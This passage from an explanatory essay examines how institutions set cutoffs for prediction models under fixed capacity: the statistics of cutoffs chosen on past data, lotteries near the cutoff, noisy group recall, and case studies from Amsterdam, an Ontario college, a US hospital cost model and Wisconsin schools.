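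The Trump administration takes a much stricter view of race-conscious decisions. The Justice Department says the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar conflict in *Ricci*, writing that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

Kim's argument is strongest when designers use group data to improve a model and no applicant's own race affects their result. It gives little support to separate cutoffs in hiring, which section 106 explicitly bans. The disagreement matters most for choosing between models. Under the Justice Department's reading, someone who claims disparate impact has to identify an equally effective practice with less unequal results. An employer can look for such a practice in advance only by comparing its models' results by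 group, and the two sides disagree about whether it may then choose a model because of those results.

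## What does a cutoff chosen on past data guarantee for new people?

An institution takes less legal risk if it sets its cutoff on past data, before it sees who is on the new list. But it then has to assume that the new people resemble the old ones closely enough that the number above the cutoff stays within the budget, and that recall and the recall gap stay close to what it measured. Recall is harder to check than the number selected, because outcomes arrive late and in small numbers.

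### Ranking a batch or fixing a cutoff in advance

A school that scores all its pupils in September can fill its K places exactly by ranking the pupils and selecting the top K, whatever their scores are. This doesn't guarantee how many of the selected pupils need help, but *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) presents a method that estimates the share of wrong selections as an institution tightens or relaxes a cutoff to fill its places.

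An emergency department has to decide about each patient before the next one arrives, so it needs a cutoff in advance. A cutoff set in advance fits the budget only approximately. This is true even of the rule that Singh and colleagues say "mathematically prevents" interventions from exceeding capacity, because its cutoff comes from validation scores.

The usual cutoff is the k-th highest of m past scores. Suppose that past and new people are random draws from the same population and that no scores tie. The past scores divide the scale into m + 1 intervals, and a new person's score is equally likely to land in any of them. Since k intervals lie above the cutoff, a new person has a chance of k/(m + 1) of scoring above it, averaged over all the past samples the institution might have drawn. For the one sample it did draw, the share of the population above the cutoff could be higher or lower.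 That share follows the distribution

Beta(k, m + 1 − k)

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) has a short proof that replaces each score with its percentile in the population. The percentiles of randomly drawn people behave like uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so the k-th highest of m of them has a Beta distribution.

Suppose a programme has 100 places, expects 1,000 people and has 1,000 past scores. The table compares the results of setting the cutoff at the 100th highest past score with those of setting it higher to leave a safety margin.

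| Past score used as the cutoff | Average number selected | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 100 | Places empty on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100th highest | 100 | 13 | 47% | 5 |
| 90th highest | 90 | 13 | 20% | 12 |
| 79th highest | 79 | 12 | 4% | 21 |

About half of the variance comes from estimating the cutoff from past data, and half from chance in which new people turn up. More past data reduces only the first part. With 100,000 past scores, the standard deviation would still be about 9.5.

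A budget in money is harder to keep to, because people differ in what they cost and some never take up the offer. *Empirical Welfare Maximization with Constraints* (Sun, 2023) studies how to choose eligibility rules for welfare programmes from experimental data. Sun proves that the obvious approach, picking the most beneficial rule whose estimated cost fits the budget, overspends half the time in a simple case with one threshold and uncertain take-up. A larger sample makes the overspending smaller but no less likely.

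Sun's "mistake-controlling" rule adds a safety margin by considering only eligibility rules whose estimated cost is below the budget by a set number of standard errors, about 2.6 in the main application. Sun tested it on data from an Oregon experiment with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 500 simulated samples, it overspent 8% of the time, against a target of 5%, because the guarantee holds only approximately in finite samples. The obvious approach, which has no margin, overspent in 35.4% of samples according to Sun's table, though the paper's text gives 19.4%. However, the mistake-controlling rule lost 60% of the achievable health benefit, compared with 6% for the obvious approach.

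Sun also proves that no method can both keep to the budget and achieve the highest possible benefit across all plausible populations. An institution therefore has to decide whether overspending or losing some benefit is worse. If it can borrow staff or money for a few weeks, it may prefer a small margin and some overspending.

### When people arrive one at a time

A ward that can handle 10 alerts a day might choose a cutoff that produces 10 alerts a day on average. If alerts arrive independently, the daily number follows a Poisson distribution, and about 42% of days will bring more than 10. On average, 1.25 alerts a day will get no response and capacity for 1.25 alerts will go unused. To bring the share of overloaded days below 5%, the ward would have to raise the cutoff until alerts averaged about 6 a day, which would leave about 40% of its capacity unused.

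Letting alerts wait until the next day fills places that would otherwise go unused, but it creates a backlog. With an average of 10 alerts a day for 10 places, the expected backlog is about 23 alerts after 100 days and 46 after a year, and it keeps growing. With an average of 9 alerts a day, it settles at about three. This can work for reviewing benefit applications, but not for patients who are deteriorating.

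The ward can also adjust the cutoff as it goes. Suppose it raises the cutoff by 0.005 for each alert above 10 in a day and lowers it by 0.005 for each alert below 10. The total change in the cutoff is then proportional to the sum of all past overshoots and undershoots. If the cutoff has risen by 0.10 after 100 days, the ward has had exactly 20 alerts too many, or 0.2 a day. As long as the cutoff stays within a fixed range, the average error per day shrinks towards zero, whatever order people arrive in and however the population changes. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) describes this running sum as the reason why a related method, adaptive conformal inference, achieves its guarantees. For the ward, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so there could still be 18 alerts on a single day.

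Adjusting the cutoff creates a fairness problem, because two people with the same score can get different answers on different days. Re-ranking everybody each day would avoid that, but it could take places away from people who already had them. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) proposes a compromise for settings such as drug discovery, in which candidates on the waiting list can be selected later and those already selected keep their places.

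### Ties and lotteries near the cutoff

Ties can make a cutoff unstable. In the 1,000-person example, 120 people score 0.6 or more and there are 120 places. If one more person scored 0.6, a cutoff of 0.6 would exceed the budget, so the rule would move to 0.8 and select only 40 people. An institution that drew 1,000 past scores from this population would find more than 120 people at 0.6 or above almost half the time, and would then leave about 80 places empty. A randomised cutoff, with a lottery among the people tied at 0.6, prevents this without losing any expected cases.

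Some philosophers and computer scientists would extend the lottery to people whose scores differ. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness is about respecting people's claims to a good. Broome argued that if two patients with equal claims to a kidney should have equal chances of getting it, it is implausible that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have none. Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, so a strict cutoff commits the institution to the model's mistakes. If several employers use the same model, they will all reject the same people.

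The cutoff's position is also uncertain. When 1,000 past scores determine a 10% cutoff, the true share above it is usually between about 8% and 12%. Whether someone ranked in that range gets a place depends partly on who happened to be in the past sample.

A lottery over everybody would find fewer cases, however. If each person's chance of a place in the example were proportional to their score, which is close to what Broome's view implies, the institution would find about 49 cases, compared with 80 under the strict cutoff. *fair by chance on the use of algorithms in therapeutic decisions* (2026) argues that each patient's chance of treatment should match their score, and accepts a similar loss, since treatment may then not go to those who would respond best.

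The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a tiny claim won such a draw against someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the highest scorers and randomises the rest among people near the cutoff. They tested it on Swiss unemployment data with places for a quarter of people, giving half of the places to the highest scorers and half to the next group by weighted lottery. Precision fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from about 63%. They do not recommend lotteries in criminal justice, where each defendant has a right to a decision on their own case.

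Partial lotteries have two cutoffs, one for entering the draw and a higher one for being accepted without it. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) studied reviews from two machine learning conferences and a Swiss research funder. They found that under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 0.3. Another objection, from *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), is that many funders draw at random from all proposals above a minimum standard, so a clearly weaker proposal can win while a stronger one loses.

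Goldberg and colleagues propose a "clipped linear lottery", in which a person's chance of a place rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line as their score increases. The institution chooses the slope, then shifts the line up or down until the chances add up to the number of places. In the example, with a slope of 2.5, everyone at 0.8 gets a place, people at 0.6 have a 69% chance and people at 0.4 have a 19% chance. The chances add up to 120, and an existing sampling method fills exactly that many places. The institution finds about 75 cases instead of 80, and a change of 0.01 in a person's score changes their chance by at most 2.5 percentage points.

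Whether that is worth five cases is a moral judgement. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh, 2025) defends lotteries even when people's claims are not exactly equal, particularly as an alternative to arbitrary and highly standardised criteria. The case for a lottery is strongest among people whose scores are too close for the model to tell apart, where it also gives up the fewest cases.

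### How noisy a group's recall is

An institution measures recall only on people who turned out to be high-risk, and a group may have few of them. If a group has 50 high-risk people in the past data and the institution finds 20, recall is 0.4, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 0.07. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.55. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 600 high-risk people in the group, or 6,000 records at a 10% base rate.

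The gap between groups is even noisier, because it combines the errors of both. In the 1,000-person example, the gap of 0.166 between groups A and B is computed from 122 and 94 high-risk people. Its standard error is 0.065, so if the example were a sample from a larger population, the gap there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.29.

Chance also exaggerates the recall gap when there are many groups, because Δ is the largest difference between any two. If five groups each have 50 high-risk people and a true recall of 0.4, the true gap is zero, but the measured Δ would average about 0.16. An auditor should compare a measured gap with what chance would produce before attributing it to the model.

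The same noise limits how well separate cutoffs can equalize recall between groups. Suppose an institution sets a separate cutoff for each of two groups, and each finds 20 of the 50 past high-risk people in its group. Recall on the past data is equal, but the true recall at each cutoff follows a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the two groups' true recall will differ by about 8 percentage points on average.

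Judging a cutoff on the same data used to choose it adds another error, because the cutoff that looks best often does so by chance. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends setting the cutoff on one sample, fixing it, and measuring error rates and workload on a separate audit sample. The exact intervals then apply, but only to a rate that the institution named in advance at that one cutoff. If the institution tries twenty cutoffs on the audit sample and reports the best, the intervals no longer hold.

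### What finite-sample methods promise

Some methods account for noise in the past data when choosing the cutoff, so that their guarantees hold with limited data. The guarantees differ between methods.

Neyman-Pearson classification limits the more serious type of error and makes the other as small as possible within that limit. Suppose a bank has the credit scores of 500 past defaulters and wants to be 95% sure of approving no more than 10% of future defaulters. A cutoff at the 50th highest score would break that limit about half the time. By the Beta law, the bank should use the 39th highest score, which leaves a 4% risk of breaking the limit.

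*Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2023) extends this to fairness between two groups. Its method sets the groups' cutoffs together so that, with high probability, the rate of the serious error stays below its limit and the groups' rates of the other error differ by less than a chosen tolerance ε. The tolerance is needed because no method can guarantee exact equality from a finite sample. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the score distributions. But American law forbids separate cutoffs by race or sex for loans and credit cards, which are the paper's main examples.

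*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method with a weaker promise. Say an institution wants to miss no more than 40% of high-risk people, and has 50 past cases. It treats the next high-risk person as a 51st case and assumes the worst, that it will miss them. It then picks the highest cutoff at which

(past misses + 1)/51 ≤ 0.4

which allows 19 misses. The average miss rate is then at most 0.4. It is also not far below that, since *ReCIRC* (2026) notes that the bound is nearly tight. Here the average is 20/51, or 0.39.

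*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the average is over all the past samples the institution might have had. For the cutoff the institution actually uses, the Beta law gives a 45% chance of missing more than 40% of future high-risk people. A hospital manager who hears "the miss rate is guaranteed to be below 40%" would probably not expect that.

The basic method also needs an error that moves in only one direction as the cutoff moves. The miss rate qualifies, but the recall gap doesn't, because it can widen and then narrow. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) notes that the guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly for such errors and proves a replacement. If adding or removing one person from the past data barely changes the error at the chosen cutoff, the average error on new people stays close to its limit. For a general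 bounded error, any excess over the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past cases, so guaranteeing the recall gap takes far more data than guaranteeing the miss rate. Angelopoulos applies the method to predictions of reoffending, for overlapping groups by race and sex.

A binding budget sets the cutoff, and therefore the miss rate, so the institution cannot make any of these guarantees about recall. It can only estimate the miss rate and publish the uncertainty in its estimate.

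### When the new people differ from the old

All these guarantees, including those of Zwart, Fan and colleagues and the conformal methods, assume that past and new people are exchangeable, or something stronger. Exchangeable means that reordering them would not change the joint probability distribution of their data. A recession, a new intake policy or a change in how staff record data can break this assumption.

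An institution can notice only some changes from the scores. If hardship spreads and a fifth of the people who would have scored 0.4 now score 0.6, a cutoff of 0.6 selects 146 people instead of 120, and the institution notices in the first week. If everyone's true risk rises by a quarter while the scores stay the same, the cutoff still selects 120 people and recall is still 0.37, but the institution misses 170 people instead of 136 and can't tell from the scores.

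Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model built to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, shows what can go wrong even with careful preparation. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. After the city reweighted the training data, the difference almost vanished on the test data.

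The city then used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but investigations mostly increased and the success rate barely changed. The city shelved the project that November.

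Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while the city's staff had flagged only about 7% of people. As a rough estimate, if the scores were accurate for a population where half the cases deserved investigation, but the real share was 7%, a score of 0.56 would mean a real risk of about 9%. The score's odds are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, and multiplying them by the real odds of a case, 0.07/0.93, gives odds of 0.096. To investigate only people with a real risk of at least 56%, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94. The real share may have been even lower than 7%, since more than half of the city's investigations found no wrongdoing.

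Investigating a fixed number of applications, starting with the highest-ranked, would have prevented the increase without anyone having to find the right cutoff. It would not have fixed the reversal in bias, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain. Part of the reversal may be chance, because three months of applications give few wrongly flagged people in each group. It is also hard to say whether the model did worse than staff would have, because it completely replaced their screening during the pilot, leaving no comparison.

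The University of Michigan's hospital had a similar problem in the pandemic. In April 2020 it switched off its sepsis alert because the change in its patients was causing false alarms, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

People may also change their behaviour once they know about a cutoff. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) models people who can spend effort to look more deserving than they are. Those just around a sharp cutoff have the most to gain, and the effort is a waste. In the model, the best policy for a large programme is to randomise among people near the cutoff, because that removes the incentive to misrepresent themselves.

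### Checking and resetting a cutoff

To stay within the budget, the institution can recalculate the cutoff from recent scores, but it has to choose how many to use. With 100 places for 1,000 people, the number selected has a standard deviation of 13 if the cutoff is based on the last 1,000 scores. Using only the last 200 lets the cutoff adapt faster to changes but raises the standard deviation to 23.

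The institution needs outcomes to know whether recall has fallen. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a test that continuously compares a model's error with its error before deployment. The test raises an alarm only if the error has risen substantially, and staff can then stop using the model or retrain it.

Evidence that a different decision would now be better is a more suitable trigger than a rise in error. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) tests for this directly. One of its experiments divides a fixed capacity, such as shelf space, between groups whose demand can change. Methods that looked for any change in the data raised alarms about harmless changes. Methods that tracked the loss from the current decision missed a change that shifted the best division of the capacity but barely affected that loss. For a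 programme with group-specific cutoffs, the equivalent would be a change in which group would benefit most from the next place, while the total number of cases found stays about the same.

Outcomes are also misleading once a programme works. If help with the rent keeps a family in its home, the help looks unnecessary and the model's prediction looks wrong. A lottery near the cutoff solves this, because it leaves some people without help who have the same scores as people who got it. *Improving on a Lottery* (2025) argues that replacing an existing lottery with a strict rule would lose the institution the data it needs to improve. Los Angeles already collects such data by drawing at random from its high-risk list. A programme that always takes the highest scorers would need another way to learn whether its cutoff is still in the right place.

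## What do adjustments to a model's output leave unrepaired in real systems?

Keeping a cutoff in the right place doesn't improve the underlying score. Group-specific cutoffs change how many people are selected from each group, but not how people are ranked within it. When the institution in the 1,000-person example moved 18 places to group B, it drew lots among 60 people who all scored 0.4 and reached about 7 high-risk people. Twenty-four of the 60 were high-risk, so with a model that could tell them apart, the institution could have filled all 18 places with high-risk people. No adjustment to the output can identify those 24 people, because the score doesn't contain the information to distinguish them from the other 36.

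### When a correction throws away the answer

An adjustment can also fail when the institution's own data would support a much better rule. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case where the data record each person's group and test result. Both predict the outcome well, but the group predicts it slightly better.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 people are high-risk, with 475 of them in the first group and 25 in the second, while the 500 low-risk people split the other way. A test correctly classifies 90% of high-risk people and 90% of low-risk people in each group. A model trained only to minimize mistakes ignores the test and labels everyone in the first group high-risk and everyone in the second low-risk, which makes it right 95% of the time. The institution has 500 places and wants equalized odds.

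| Rule for the 500 places | Found in the first group | Found in the second group | Recall in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's label | 475 of 475 | 0 of 25 | 1 and 0 |
| The label, corrected afterwards | 237.5 of 475 | 12.5 of 25 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The test result | 427.5 of 475 | 22.5 of 25 | 0.9 and 0.9 |

The corrected label selects people at random from all 1,000. Everyone in a group starts with the same label, so the correction has to give them all the same chance of selection, and equal recall then requires that chance to be the same in both groups. Selecting everyone with a positive test would have met the same requirement and found 450 high-risk people instead of 250.

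Reducing the prediction to a yes or a no causes much of the damage. A calibrated score based on both group and test result would be about 0.99 for people in the first group who test positive and 0.68 for those who test negative, compared with 0.32 and 0.01 in the second group. A cutoff between 0.68 and 0.99 for the first group and between 0.01 and 0.32 for the second would select exactly the people who tested positive. An institution that buys a model should therefore ask the vendor for scores and not just flags.

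Woodworth and colleagues accept that correcting a model's output afterwards works as well as any other method if the original score is close to the best that any model could produce. But limited data doesn't guarantee such a score, and many models have to be simple. If the model in this example is allowed to use only one of the two facts, it uses group membership, and correcting its output again produces a lottery. A short scorecard could fail in the same way.

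Their remedy is to train on half of the data while limiting the difference between groups, then use the other half to correct what remains. This requires access to the training process. The example is also extreme, since few real groups differ as much as 95% and 5%. In the public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, group-specific cutoffs closed large gaps with almost no loss of accuracy.

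### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues tested what a buyer of prediction software can do without access to the model's training. The buyer was a mid-sized public college in Ontario that uses the software to predict which new students will not finish their programmes. The software chooses the algorithm, which the college's staff cannot change, and they can see little of how it prepares the data. Advisers contact the students it flags.

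The researchers could not run experiments on the live system, so they built a replica by training a model of the same general type on the college's records, using 46 facts the college knows when a student enrols. The data covered 168,550 first-semester records, 97,599 for domestic students and 70,951 for international students. The researchers used half of the records for training, a quarter for calibrating the scores and setting up the adjustments, and the remaining 42,138 only for testing. After that, they treated the replica as a closed box.

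They call a prediction positive when the model expects the student to succeed, so their false positive is a struggling student whom the college misses, and their false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. The results below for domestic and international students reverse this labelling, so recall is the share of unsuccessful students whom the model flags.

| Adjustment | Flagged, domestic and international | Recall, domestic and international | Predictions changed |
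|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% and 8.4% | 0.562 and 0.437 | 0 |
| GetFair | 20.6% and 8.4% | 0.501 and 0.436 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24.4% and 8.4% | 0.562 and 0.437 | 0 |
| Reject option | 28.7% and 7.9% | 0.616 and 0.418 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | 24.4% and 8.8% | 0.562 and 0.449 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% and 4.4% | 0.562 and 0.227 | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 53.0% and 56.4% | 0.836 and 0.913 | 15,485 |

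GetFair, the single-cutoff method, narrowed the gap in flagging rates between domestic and international students from 16.0 to 12.2 percentage points by taking 942 students off the list, almost all of them domestic. The published rates imply that more than half of those students later left or failed. This is levelling down, because international students gained nothing. Giving fairness more weight did not help, since at weights of 0.7 and above the method returned a cutoff close to the original. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the starting level, so the paper's own tests did not show the accuracy loss it lists among GetFair's limitations.

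Decoupled classifiers, which refit the scores separately for each group, reproduced the original list almost exactly.

Two of the methods widened the gap. The reject option changes predictions only for students whose estimated chance of success is between 0.4 and 0.6, predicting success for everyone in the disadvantaged group and failure for everyone else. Bias mitigation uses a second model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, then replaces predictions that seem biased against the disadvantaged group. Both methods need to know which group is disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions assumed it was the smallest one. That was international students, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them.

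Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, each time taking an international student off the flagged list. The published rates imply that about 570 of those students later left or failed. The method counted a prediction of success as a favour, but it meant that no adviser would call the student. The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with fewer predicted successes as disadvantaged. The reject option narrowed the gap in flagging to 8.6 points but missed more struggling domestic students. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its checks could act only on a minority.

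Group-balanced conformal prediction, as the researchers adapted it, sets a cutoff for each group so that the same share of every group is predicted to succeed. It produced the most even flagging, at just over half of all students. The college's unadjusted cutoff flags between 8% and 25% of students, depending on the group, which is about what its advisers can handle. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, flagging half would give each adviser about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term. The advisers' limited capacity would reduce the high recall in the last row. If they could reach only about 7,400 students in the test data, as many as the original model flagged, and chose them at random from the longer list, they would find roughly 3,100 struggling students, compared with about 5,900 on the original list.

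### Fairness theatre

The clearest case of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre came from modification with bias scores, a method that changes predictions until the difference between groups falls below a set limit. When they applied it to gender, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap in recognising successful students, it met the limit by predicting success for nearly everybody.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
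|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students predicted to succeed | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| Unsuccessful students flagged | 43.9% | 16.3% | 59.4% | 26.6% |

A dashboard with only the first row would show the gap between women and men shrinking from 3.5 points to 0.3. The second row shows that the college no longer identifies most of the struggling students it used to find. Based on the published rates, roughly 3,400 of the 4,842 changed predictions were for students who left or failed.

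The researchers use "fairness theatre" only for cases like this, in which the reported measures converge while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. The term doesn't cover methods that change nothing, and it doesn't imply deliberate deception. A college that can adjust only the outputs will tend to optimise whatever it can measure in them. The choice of measure matters a lot, since a dashboard that included the miss rate would have revealed the problem at once.

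Results for small groups were poor throughout. The records combined non-binary students, students who preferred not to say and students with missing data into a single category of 154 people, 42 of whom were in the test data. The model wrongly flagged a third of the roughly 18 successful students in this category. Flagging one student more or fewer would change that rate by more than five percentage points, and no method had enough data to correct it reliably. The researchers did not test a seventh method, xOrder, because it handles only two groups at a time and they estimated that comparing domestic with international students would take months of computing.

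The study is limited to one college, and the researchers could not check whether the replica's predictions match those of the live system. The outcome lumps together students who failed, ran out of money or transferred elsewhere. Some students had received help in the past, which the records do not include.

The researchers' conclusions also understate how much these failures depended on their own choices. Half the students were flagged because the researchers set a target of 50% predicted success, whereas a target of about 82% would have flagged as many students as the original model did. The misdirected corrections came from their use of group size. They ran all six adjustments without a cap on the number of students flagged, so the study did not test the rule that best suits a fixed budget, which is to fill the same number of places using separate cutoffs for each group. The study is good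 evidence that ready-made fairness methods can fail badly when a buyer applies them without checking who gains, but weaker evidence about what a carefully chosen adjustment could do.

### A score that predicts the wrong thing

A college that checked all of this would still depend on the outcome the vendor chose to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that this choice mattered more than any later adjustment to the scores.

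They studied a commercial model that a large American academic hospital used to offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score were automatically identified for the programme. Those above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

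The model did not use race. It predicted the next year's medical costs, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

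Illness leads to spending only when a patient gets care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients costs an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

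A calibration audit against the recorded outcome would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the outcome itself. Applying fairness rules to that outcome can make matters worse. In Corbett-Davies and colleagues' hospital example, equalising miss rates for high-cost patients took places away from Black patients. Where the law allows it, a lower cutoff for Black patients would bring more of them into the programme, but it would still admit those with the highest expected spending first, so a very sick person who rarely sees a doctor would remain near the bottom of the list.

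Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect of a better target in two ways, which people sometimes confuse. The first was a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that no actual model produced.

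The second was an experiment in which they trained new models in the same way on different targets. In the top 3% of patients, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% were Black when it predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. They also compared ways of filling the programme's actual places, which equalled 1.3% of the sample.

| How the places go out | Black share of places | Share of all active chronic illnesses reached |
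|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors deciding | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar predicted costs, at the actual enrolment rates | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of active illnesses | 29.2% | 7.6% |

With the number of places fixed, changing the target from cost to illness selected patients who accounted for more of the total illness and gave more places to Black patients. This avoided the usual trade-off between fairness and efficiency because the old target had been giving some places to less sick patients. A hospital that cared only about spending would be worse off, because the selected patients would account for 6.7% of all costs instead of 10.0%.

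Unlike the Ontario college, these researchers had the model's inputs, its outputs and the target it was trained on, and the manufacturer cooperated. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. NIHCM, an American health care research foundation, puts the reduction at 84%. Only the manufacturer could make this repair, because it required changing what the model predicts.

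### Why the people at highest risk may not gain the most

Even a model with the right target predicts who is in trouble, while a programme needs to know whom it can help. Obermeyer and colleagues describe how health care links the two by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. An institution can rank people by risk if that assumption holds, but otherwise the list of people it can help most may be quite different.

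Suppose the programme in the 1,000-person example prevents only a tenth of the cases among people who score 0.8, because help reaches them too late, but three-tenths of the cases at 0.6 and half of those at 0.4 or below. A place given to someone at 0.8 then prevents 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 of a case on average, compared with 0.18 at 0.6 and 0.20 at 0.4.

| Rule for the 120 places | High-risk people found | Precision | Recall in A and B | Cases prevented |
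|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 80 | 0.667 | 0.443 and 0.277 | 17.6 |
| Highest expected benefit first | 48 | 0.400 | 0.212 and 0.236 | 24.0 |

The second list has lower precision and recall but prevents a third more cases. The gap in recall between the groups also nearly disappears, though only because of how many people in each group happen to score 0.4. Someone who evaluated only the classifier's errors would choose the wrong list. If the programme prevented the same share of cases at every score, the two rules would pick the same people.

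Two people with the same risk can also differ in how much an intervention would help them. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, compares a student who may leave college because the work is too hard with one who plans to quit to start a technology company. Academic counselling could help the first far more than the second.

Selecting one person can also benefit others. Narayanan cites a study arguing that early COVID-19 vaccines would have saved far more lives if they had gone to the most socially active people instead of the oldest. The chapter does not conclude that governments should have done this, since the policy would reward risky behaviour and neglect a duty to the frail.

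The same objection applies to the table. Its second rule gives no help to the 40 people at highest risk, so anyone who thinks the worst-off should be helped first will prefer the first rule, even though it prevents fewer cases.

### What happened on either side of Wisconsin's cutoff

To target by benefit, an institution has to know what its help achieves, which Wisconsin's experience shows is hard to find out. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a score estimating each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students to graduation.

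The score ranked students well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The department set its threshold early on, partly to keep the number of students in each category manageable. In practice, students were labelled high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 0.755. About 11% of students got this label, and the department advised schools to attend to them first.

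Perdomo and colleagues used that cutoff as a natural experiment, in a method called a regression discontinuity design. Students scoring 0.754 and 0.756 are almost alike, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If students just below the cutoff graduate more often than those just above it, the label and the help that follows it are the likely cause. The researchers compared students within 0.01 of each cutoff, in districts that used the system, and adjusted for the gradual change in graduation rates as the score rises.

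| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect. In a 2014 randomised trial of a similar early warning system, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, schools that adopted the system had slightly less chronic absence after a year. The trial found no effect on the other outcomes measured, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year randomised trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions.

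One explanation is that the label led to little help for students. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and that no one systematically recorded what help students received. Without those records, we can't tell whether the help was ineffective or students never received it.

The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff. It does not show what the label did for a student with a 30% chance of graduating. To determine whether schools should have started with the students at greatest risk or with those nearer the middle, researchers would need an estimate at each level of risk. If each were as uncertain as the one for the high-risk label, two of them would have to differ by almost 10 points before researchers could distinguish the difference from chance. There is a good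 practical reason to rank by risk when nothing better is available, because a model can learn risk from every past record but can learn benefit only by comparing similar people who did and did not get help.

A trial could compare selection by risk with selection by expected benefit. The institution would draw up a list by each method, give places to everybody on both lists, and draw lots among the people on only one. Comparing outcomes for the winners and losers of the draw would then show which list has more of the people whom the programme helps most.

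The Wisconsin study also found a fault that adjusting the output could repair. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students close to 0.6. Schools that started with the lowest scores would reach these White students before non-White students at equal risk. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group would remove this gap, if the law allowed a public body to use race in that way.

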